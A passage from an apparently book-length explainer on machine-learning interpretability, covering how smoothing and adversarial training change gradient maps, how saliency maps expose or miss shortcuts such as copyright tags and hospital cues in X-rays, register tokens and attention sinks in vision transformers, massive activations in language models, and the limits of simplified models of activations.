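The extra variance is large compared with the fine pattern's variance of 0.25 but small compared with the broad pattern's 100, so the fine pattern almost disappears from the gradient relative to the broad one. The gradient also aligns better with the difference between the two classes' average images, which is mostly broad. The angle between them falls from 83 to 41 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this alignment for the worst case. Their proof doesn't cover deep networks, but the maps of deep networks change in the same way. Mouton and colleagues show raw gradient maps of a kidney scan for two networks. The map for an ordinary network looks almost like noise, while the map for an adversarially trained one concentrates on relevant anatomy.

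Adversarial training may also clean up gradients in other ways. Crawford and colleagues found that it protects against bugs as well as non-robust features, which suggests it removes some of the narrow dips in the network's function. If Gorton and Lewis are right, it also reduces the overlap between unrelated features, so fewer irrelevant patterns affect each class score.

In all of these explanations, the map is cleaner because the network computes something different. At least in the worked example, the speckle in the ordinary network's map included a pattern that network was using.

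### A clean map of a different network

In their March 2026 study, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made raw gradient maps sparser and steadier when they added noise to the image, but the maps unexpectedly changed more relative to the change in the class scores. On ImageNette, this measure of instability rose from 2.74 to 2.88. The researchers therefore added a block that blurs activation maps, which lowered it to 2.77. The block reduced instability on all three datasets, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, and never to the level of the ordinary network. The measure may be part of the problem, because a network whose scores hardly change can do badly on it even if its map is fairly steady.

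Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring how far performance fell. On ImageNette, raw gradient maps scored 0.13 for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network and 0.19 with the blurring block (higher is better). Each map was tested on the network it came from, so the improvement doesn't carry over to the original network unless both rely on the same features.

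There is good evidence that ordinary and adversarially trained networks often classify the same image differently. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, one ResNet-50 was right and the other wrong on 7,142 of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs (14%).

People can easily carry a judgement of the map over to the network, as a study by Bhusal and colleagues shows. Participants saw maps for images from CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, then rated their trust in the model's classification from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with the blurring block. The least trusted networks were the most accurate on ordinary images, but they were also far easier to attack. Their accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 5%, compared with 54% for the most trusted networks. Someone worried about attackers would therefore have been right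 to distrust them, but the participants had seen only how clean the maps were.

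## Shortcuts that a cleaned map shows and shortcuts that it misses

Smoothed maps have exposed some serious faults in image classifiers. In many cases the classifier relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails to when conditions change. The best-known example is a line of text on photographs of horses.

### The horse tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small edge patterns in eight overlapping regions of a picture and takes a weighted sum of the results. Their average precision at finding horses was similar, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

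The researchers made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the score among the pixels in proportion to their contributions. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where the photographer's copyright tag was. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the dataset.

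Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from the photographs. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues from this case that a map of a single test image can sometimes be enough to expose such a fault.

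The map that exposed the tag was already coarse. The Fisher vector classifier doesn't connect its output to individual pixels, so the researchers spread each local pattern's score evenly over the patch it came from. They later shrank the maps further so they could automatically group similar ones. Two of the four groups for "horse" highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

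The same sorting revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through the network's maps by eye. Their software had made photographs square by repeating the border pixels to fill the margins. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. The maps contained evidence of this, but a strip of empty sky at the edge of a picture is easy to overlook. Changing how the software filled the margins strongly affected the network's output.

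### Why a tag survives smoothing

Suppose a shortcut adds 5 to a class score, and the map of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph also contains random speckle with a typical size of 0.005 per pixel. The shortcut could be a 32 by 32 pixel tag, or something like a slight colour cast spread evenly over the whole picture. Averaging the map in 16 by 16 pixel blocks makes the speckle 16 times weaker but leaves the shortcut's score per pixel the same.

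| Shortcut | Score per pixel | Strength relative to raw speckle | Strength relative to smoothed speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag of 32 by 32 pixels | 0.005 | 1 | 16 |
| Spread over the whole picture | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Smoothing makes the tag much easier to see. The shortcut that covers the whole picture adds as much to the class score as the tag does, but it is invisible before smoothing and still weaker than the speckle afterwards. Smoothing doesn't cause this unless the shortcut is a fine pattern with alternating signs, which averaging would cancel, as it did for the four-pixel classifier.

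A tag usually survives SmoothGrad too. Printed text has strong contrast, so it stays legible under noise that would hide faint fur.

The tag is also easier to notice if it is always in the same place. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate weights for each region, so it could learn to detect text in one corner. A person who sees the same bright corner in many maps will eventually wonder what is there. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that many shortcuts change position from image to image or occur only rarely, which makes them harder to find by looking at single maps. Its method divides each image into meaningful regions, such as objects and background, and tabulates how much of the score falls on each kind of region over many images.

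Bacha and George tested their smoothed maps by planting a compact shortcut, a small patch, in a growing share of CIFAR-10 training images. They then added the same patch to test photographs of ships to see if the network would call them dogs. As the patch became more common in training, more of the top 10% of map pixels fell inside it.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In all these cases, the researchers either knew about the shortcut in advance or recognised it when they saw it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

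They used X-rays of hands, which a network sorted into five stages of growth, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set they tied one of three artificial signals to a single class:

- a hospital tag reading "MGH"
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background

Before testing whether explanations would show that a network relied on the signal, the researchers checked that it did. They added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class tied to the signal. They called a network "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time. A "normal" network switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

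They then compared four kinds of attribution map: raw gradients, SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 15% noise, Integrated Gradients, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network. They measured how alike two maps look using structural similarity, and treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The first measure is for someone who already suspects the signal. It compares a spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal.

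| Images | Tag, raw gradient | Tag, SmoothGrad | Blur, raw gradient | Blur, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knees | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The maps were much better at showing the tag than at showing the blur, and SmoothGrad did about as well as the raw gradient on both. So smoothing did not cause the failure on blurred backgrounds.

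The size of the gap is less certain. The ideal map for a tag is a small bright patch, while the ideal map for blur fills the whole background. A map of scattered dots can't look much like a filled background, even if every dot is in the right place. An appendix reports similarities of 0.70 for raw gradients and 0.84 for SmoothGrad on blurred hand X-rays, under what appears to be the same measure, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.21 and 0.20 in the table.

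We still have good reason to expect gradient maps to miss blur. Suppose a detector scores a row of four pixels by starting at 1 and subtracting the squared difference between each pair of neighbours. A flat grey row (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 1, and a sharper row (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7) scores 0.52. The flat row has the highest possible score, so all four gradients there are zero. SmoothGrad also gives zero with enough noisy copies, because the effects of positive and negative noise cancel. Integrated Gradients gives zero too, since every image on the path from black to grey is flat. All three maps are blank, although the detector responds only to flatness. Real blurred backgrounds aren't perfectly flat, so their maps would show something, but there is little to highlight because the cue is an absence of detail.

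### False alarms and unsuspecting users

Adebayo and colleagues also gave tagged images to normal networks, which didn't rely on the tag. The maps often highlighted it anyway. For dogs, the normal networks' raw gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 with the ideal tag-only map, compared with 0.71 for the spurious networks. SmoothGrad did little better, with 0.73 for normal networks and 0.76 for spurious ones. The similarity measure may partly explain these scores, since two mostly dark maps look alike. The networks may also have responded to the tag too weakly to change their answers, as Kim and colleagues' network may have responded to its useless patch. A bright tag in a map is a reason to try removing the tag, but it doesn't prove that the network depends on it.

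A third measure, for users who have only ordinary images without the signal, compares the maps that spurious and normal networks produce for those images. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if the maps look alike, nothing would alert the user. In the tag experiments, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for raw gradients and SmoothGrad, which is weak by their scale, so the maps differed. But two normal networks can also produce quite different maps, and a user who notices a difference still can't tell that it has to do with a tag that isn't in the picture. I think the researchers are right that this case is close to hopeless, though more because the tag is missing than because of these scores.

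The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the classifier's answers. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible shortcuts.

| Median rating | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
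|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The concept scores came from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Only people who had both these scores and a warning clearly rejected the spurious network. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have made people more doubtful without convincing them that the network was faulty. Nobody saw raw gradient maps, so the study can't show whether smoothing helped or hurt.

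*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation reveal them.

More recent work relies less on people looking at maps. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text, and adds up how much each contributes to the answer. For chest X-rays with written reports, the text normally contributed 71.7% of the total. After the researchers planted a hospital token in the images, the image contributed 77.7%. An automatic threshold flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A total like this could in principle pick up a shortcut spread over the whole image, but the study planted only compact markers.

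*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) deals with cues that people can't see. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, when a human viewer can't, so looking at the map won't help the viewer recognise the cue. The method instead finds regions that may be linked to sex or another sensitive attribute by correlating how maps rank the regions of an image.

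### X-rays that give away the hospital

A clear case of a spread-out shortcut comes from medicine. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

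A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

This is probably because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. In a mixed test set, a network can get most comparisons right just by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

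To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

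The more useful the hospital was as a clue to pneumonia, the better the network seemed to perform at the training hospitals and the worse it performed in Indiana. When the hospital was useless as a clue, the two results were nearly the same. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern at the training hospitals is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

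To find out how the networks recognised the hospital, the researchers trained a separate network for that task, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two training hospitals. They divided its map of each X-ray into 49 squares and measured how well each square alone identified the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 squares did so with at least 95% certainty. The cause could be something like the scanner settings or the hospital's file compression. But each square also reflects pixels outside it, so a strong cue in one place may have influenced several squares.

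Their maps of individual X-rays, by contrast, show a few bright spots, mainly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Zech and colleagues explain that they had to subtract the average over all squares to make the strongest spots visible. Suppose 48 squares each contribute 3 to the score and the square with the token contributes 10. The token then supplies about 6% of the total. After subtracting the average of 3.14, the token has 6.86 and every other square has −0.14, so the network seems to use only the token. Here the cleaning hid most of the shortcut, and a hospital that responded by cropping out the tokens would have left that part in place.

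Networks can detect differences within a single hospital just as easily. One network perfectly distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, from those taken in the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. The researchers later found that the two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's files had inverted colours and distinctive text.

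*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where a coarse map may have hidden local shortcuts. For one network, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edge of the heart. Finer gradient maps highlighted those areas too, but also showed heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. A wire is far thinner than a square of the Grad-CAM grid, so we would expect this difference if the network used the wires. But the comparison uses only a few example images, and gradient maps can highlight things a network doesn't rely on, so someone would have to remove the wires from the images to be sure.

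### Checks that do not use maps

The most direct way to check for a shortcut is to apply the elimination test, altering the suspected signal to see whether the network's answer changes. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that their maps highlighted the left and right markers on chest X-rays, so they swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect, so the change didn't come merely from pasting something into the image.

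This check works equally well for a signal that covers the whole picture. Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of other images and confirmed that their networks relied on blur, which none of the maps had shown reliably. A hospital could likewise invert the colours of an X-ray or recompress the file. The difficulty is knowing what to alter. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to turn COVID-negative X-rays into convincing COVID-positive ones, and the reverse, then looked at what it had changed. It altered the lungs, as it should, but also the markers and the brightness of the image borders. *RoentMod*, a newer tool, makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays for the same purpose.

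Researchers can test for shortcuts without having a particular one in mind by removing the part of the image that ought to matter. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested networks on chest X-rays with the lungs blacked out and on X-rays with everything else blacked out. For all five conditions they studied, networks trained on complete X-rays did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. This test can detect both local and spread-out shortcuts, as long as they lie at least partly outside the lungs.

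But blacking out a region can create a new clue. In a similar experiment with photographs of the eye, the researchers enlarged the visible area around the optic disc only for patients with glaucoma. One network then separated the patients perfectly by the size of that area. Some signs of disease, such as fluid around the lungs, can also lie outside the mask, and the heart matters for one of the five conditions. Sourget and colleagues therefore repeated the chest test with rectangular masks, which hide the outline of the lungs and cover more of the area around them. Networks trained on images with the whole rectangle hidden still had an AUC of at least 0.74.

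Testing on data from elsewhere doesn't require guessing what the shortcut is, and it exposed the problem in the pneumonia study. But a drop in performance can have other causes. The best network Harkness and colleagues tested fell from an AUC of 0.78 at an unfamiliar British hospital to 0.71 at a Spanish one. In the British data, an X-ray counted as positive if the patient tested positive between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it. In the Spanish data, the positive test had to fall within 24 hours of the X-ray, so the two datasets defined the disease differently.

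A network can also pass the test by using a shortcut that works in both sets of data. DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and some of the remaining performance may not have come from signs of disease. Patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from other patients in both sets, and the networks had learned to use shoulder position.

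## Stray bright spots in the activation maps of vision transformers

Activation maps from vision transformers, a common design for image models, often have bright spots over empty sky or a plain wall, where there is nothing to recognise. The activations behind these spots can affect how well the network performs, even though the spots look safe to clean away. When researchers deleted those activations from inside one network, its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

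### Patches, tokens and maps

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. The network turns each patch into a token, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and adds a position embedding, which encodes the patch's place in the grid. It also has a class token, which belongs to no patch and comes to summarize the whole image.

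Tokens exchange information through attention. To update the class token, the network gives every token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …].

The class token then receives a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where the value vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from token j. The weights are positive and always add up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different scores and values. The layer then processes each token separately.

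An attention map shows the attention weight from the class token to each patch, usually in the last layer and averaged over the heads. A feature map often shows the norm of each patch token, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both are activation maps, computed without gradients.

### Tokens with unusually large norms

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied the spots in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In the largest model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37%, or about six in a grid of 256, had one above 150. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Of the six model sizes, only the three largest had them. Two other families, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, also had them at a smaller model size, while DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, had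 none.

The large-norm tokens mostly came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues tested what information the tokens contained by training linear models to predict various things from a single token.

| Token | Position in the grid | Error in rebuilding the patch's pixels | Type of aircraft | Type of car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7% | 18.38 | 17.1% | 10.8% |
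| Large-norm patch | 22.8% | 25.23 | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| Class token | – | – | 87.3% | 91.5% |

A probe could therefore identify an aircraft from the token for a patch of empty sky almost as well as from the class token, though the sky token retained less information about its own patch. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. The probes only partly support this proposal, because they show that the information is in the token but not that the network later uses it.

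Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments and got similar results for the largest DINOv2, but results for other networks sometimes differed. In the second-largest DINOv2, some bright spots in the attention map had no matching large norm in the feature map. In PVT, a design that shrinks the grid between layers, large-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classifying images (63.5% accuracy against 69.3%).

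### Giving the network spare tokens

Darcet and colleagues then trained new networks with four extra tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any image patch and are discarded at the end. The large norms now appeared in the registers instead of the patches, and the maps became much smoother.

The table compares networks trained with and without registers. Segmentation means labelling every pixel, and its score measures overlap with the correct regions. Object discovery means drawing a box around an object without training on labelled boxes, and its score is the percentage of correct boxes.

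| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

Registers barely affected classification, but they helped two of the three networks a lot with object discovery. That task compares patch tokens, so it works less well when some of them no longer describe their patch. In a DINOv2 network with a single register, aircraft could be identified from that register 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.3% for large-norm patches in the network without one, so the registers had apparently taken over the role of those patches.

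### Subtracting a pattern tied to position

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, attribute the blotches to position embeddings instead. When they gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, leaving it only position information, the feature map showed much the same blotches as for a photograph. The blotches also stayed in roughly the same places from frame to frame of a video, and a DINOv2 trained without position embeddings didn't produce them.

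They therefore split the network's output into three parts:

output ≈ f(image) + g(position) + h(image, position).

To separate the parts, they take 768 random crops of one image, so that the same object lands at many positions. Suppose one number in the tokens has these values:

| | At the left edge | In the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's ear | 7 | 3 |
| Grass | 5 | 1 |

Moving a patch to the left edge adds 4 whatever the patch shows, so the 4 belongs to g. The ear's value is 2 higher than the grass's at every position, so that difference belongs to f. If the left edge added 4 only to grass, no single value of g would fit both the ear and the grass, and part of the effect would have to go into h. Yang and colleagues keep f and discard g and h. Separating the terms this way takes about 100 seconds or more per image, so they also trained a small extra block to predict f directly from the network's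 output.

With this block, the base-size DINOv2 improved from 83.6 to 84.8 on one segmentation test and from 30.8 to 58.0 on object discovery. Subtracting the position pattern accounts for only part of such gains. In a separate segmentation test, combining the crops without modelling position raised the score from 65.4 to 67.8, and including the position pattern raised it to 70.8.

The subtraction also seems to have removed useful information. At first, the cleaned tokens did not improve object detection, where a trained detector has to predict the coordinates of a box. Yang and colleagues suspected that the detector needed the position information they had removed, and they got better results after adding back a standard position signal.

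### Whether these are the same spots

The two groups were describing at least partly different things. Yang and colleagues mostly studied base-size networks, and neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found large-norm tokens in the base-size DINOv2. When Yang and colleagues applied their method to a DINOv2 that already had registers, its object discovery score still rose from 38.0 to 56.1, so the registers had evidently left much of the position pattern in place.

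Position information can still affect where large-norm tokens appear, even if it doesn't explain why a network needs them. Darcet and colleagues noticed that these tokens were more common in certain vertical stripes of the grid in the official DINOv2. They traced the stripes to the way the training software resized the position embeddings, and the stripes went away when they resized the embeddings more smoothly.

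Darcet and colleagues couldn't fully determine which aspects of training produce the spots. Yang and colleagues found artefacts, to varying degrees, with three kinds of position embedding and wrote that the underlying reason was unclear.

More recent explanations focus on how information about the whole image gets into background patches. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) call this "lazy aggregation" and argue that training on coarse labels lets a network use irrelevant background patches as shortcuts for the meaning of the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) similarly treats the spots as a late symptom of global information leaking into patches, and looks for the source of the leak. The problem persists in large networks, since *DINOv3* (2025) reports large-norm patches in a network with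 7 billion parameters.

### Moving the spots without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that they could control where the spots appear in an existing network. In a base-size OpenCLIP, the large norms emerged in layer 6, and fewer than ten units there were consistently very active at the affected patches. The researchers identified ten such "register neurons" in the early layers and moved the spots as follows:

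1. Add one extra token, filled with zeros, to the input.
2. For each register neuron, find its highest activation at any token and copy it to the extra token.
3. Set that neuron's activation to zero at every other token.

The spots disappeared from the image, and accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The researchers could even arrange the spots in the shape of a heart by choosing other destinations. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons didn't move the spots.

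The researchers also moved spots onto written words. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP imitates, can mistake an object for whatever someone has written on it, and attacks that exploit this succeeded 50.5% of the time. With the spots moved onto the writing, the attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time, about the same as when the researchers painted over the words. A patch under a spot apparently loses most of its own content, so a bright spot over the sky is a poor reason to think the network found evidence there.

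### Removing the activations from the network

Deleting a spot from a finished map can't affect the network's answer. The method of Yang and colleagues has almost as little effect, because it alters patch tokens only after the network has finished using them. An elimination test has to remove the activations while the network is still computing, as Jiang and colleagues did with the same OpenCLIP network.

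| Change to the register neurons | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Activations moved to an extra token | 71.3% |
| Activations set to zero | 55.6% |
| Activations set to zero, constant added to attention | 71.3% |

The constant was a fixed key and value for each attention head (a key determines a token's score), averaged over 1,000 images. It contained nothing specific to the image being processed, yet it restored all the lost accuracy. The network needs something that does what the spot does, but for this task it doesn't seem to matter whether that thing is inside the picture or stores facts about the image. This counts against the idea that the main purpose of these tokens is to store global information.

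Attention weights have to add up to 1, which suggests why a constant would be enough. A head with nothing useful to add to a token can put a weight of, say, 0.95 on a spot whose value is close to zero and spread the other 0.05 over the remaining patches, so it adds very little. If the spot stops attracting attention, the remaining weights grow to add up to 1, and the head adds 20 times as much.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found bright spots in the largest DINOv2, mostly in its early and middle layers, whose values were less than a fifth of the usual size. Setting these values to zero made little difference, but removing the attention to the spots disrupted the final patch tokens. Spots in deeper layers had values of ordinary size and added nearly the same update to every token, so removing their contribution did matter. Both kinds of spot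 look the same in an attention map.

Removing a bright spot may do no harm only because another token has taken over its role. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes dormant tokens that develop large norms after the original large-norm tokens are removed. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in models that combine images with text, removing a spot from the image can shift its attention to a similar token in the text. The attention map changes, but the answers stay nearly the same.

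Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, seem to contradict the OpenCLIP result. They removed the five most active components from large-norm tokens in DINOv2, and the similarity between the network's original and altered representations fell by only 0.31%. Doing the same to registers lowered it by 48.17%. But they used the small DINOv2, where the other two groups had found no real outliers, and selected the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms. This method selects patches whether or not a network has outliers, so the result is weak evidence about networks that have bright spots.

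### What a clean attention map leaves out

An attention map of a network with registers usually shows only the patches, so it leaves out any weight on the registers. To measure how much this omits, Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, recomputed the last attention step of four DINOv2 networks using the patches alone. The result matched the full output almost perfectly for the two smaller networks but poorly for the two larger ones. In the largest, the registers alone gave a better match than the patches did.

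In one example from the largest network, the map was clean and looked easy to interpret, but the patches' contribution had a similarity of −0.009 to the full output, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Not every image was this extreme. The spots in the older map might at least make a reader suspicious.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced every register in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy stayed at 87.0% for the largest DINOv2 and fell only from 81.9% to 81.7% for the smallest. At first, it is hard to reconcile the claim that registers dominate the output with the finding that a constant can replace them.

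Part of the answer may be that Lappe and Giese measured only what the last attention step adds to the class token, not what the token already contained. If the class token had collected enough information in earlier layers, the network could classify the image without anything specific from the registers, even if they contributed to the representation. This would resemble the network that recognises a dog by either its outline or its fur, where removing one cue doesn't change the label.

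### Very large activations in language models

Sun and colleagues mainly studied language models, whose tokens are words or pieces of words. In LLaMA2-7B, one layer produces roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence, and they found that at most four were enormous. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The enormous activations occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Those tokens received most of the attention in later layers, much as the bright patches do in images.

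The researchers changed these few activations in a single layer and then let the model run as normal. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is an average over five sets of questions.

| Change | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | Accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
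| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. The model depends on the enormous values, but their slight variation from text to text makes almost no difference. An explanation could therefore reasonably replace them with constants, but clipping them to make a plot readable would hide values the model depends on. Sun and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small model, with constants built into its attention. It performed as well as the ordinary version and never developed the enormous activations.

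Some language models depend less on massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting them to zero was only moderately harmful in Falcon-7B and apparently harmless in Falcon-2-11B. The study found no clear way to predict which models would be affected.

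## Simplified pictures of what a language model represents

Replacing a few enormous activations with constants leaves almost all of a language model's activations unchanged. Researchers who want to know what a model represents usually simplify much more. They replace all the activations at a token with a description short enough to read, and treat whatever the description omits as noise. They can test this assumption by putting the simplified activations back into the model and checking whether its predictions change.

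### Three ways to simplify activations

At each layer, the list of activations for one token has 512 numbers in a small model called Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers can simplify these lists by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. They collect the lists for many texts and find the direction with the most variation, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis both work this way. Researchers who keep two directions can plot each token as a point on a flat chart.

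Clustering sorts similar lists into groups and replaces each list with the average of its group.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned (a "feature"), and each z is that feature's strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero. In a common type called TopK, an encoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k largest positive scores as strengths and sets the others to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied public autoencoders for Pythia-70M that have 32,768 features and keep 16 of them at each token. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

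Like a blur, these methods discard what seems minor, but SVD removes variation that is weak in the texts the researcher happened to collect, whereas a blur removes fine variation. Weak variation can matter a great deal to the next layer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. Keeping only the first preserves 99.75% of the variance. But if the next layer adds the first number to 40 times the second, the discarded number has twice as much effect as the one kept.

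### Matching brackets and completing code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on new kinds of data. They trained a small transformer, with two layers and 32 numbers per token, on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The model had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening brackets.

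The trained model's first attention layer seemed to calculate how deeply nested each position was, and its second seemed to use this depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The model was almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer. Each token has a key and a query, both lists of numbers, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match its query. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, simplified them with SVD or clustering, and ran the model with the simplified versions. They also tried giving all of a token's attention to its single best match, a change that doesn't depend on any data.

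With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on short sequences whose arrangement had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On deeper sequences, even a version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right.

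Giving all the attention to the best match had the opposite effect. This version was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper sequences and agreed with it on every other test. The original sometimes ranked the right bracket first but spread too much attention over others. So someone using a simplified model to predict how accurately the original handles deep nesting could guess too high or too low.

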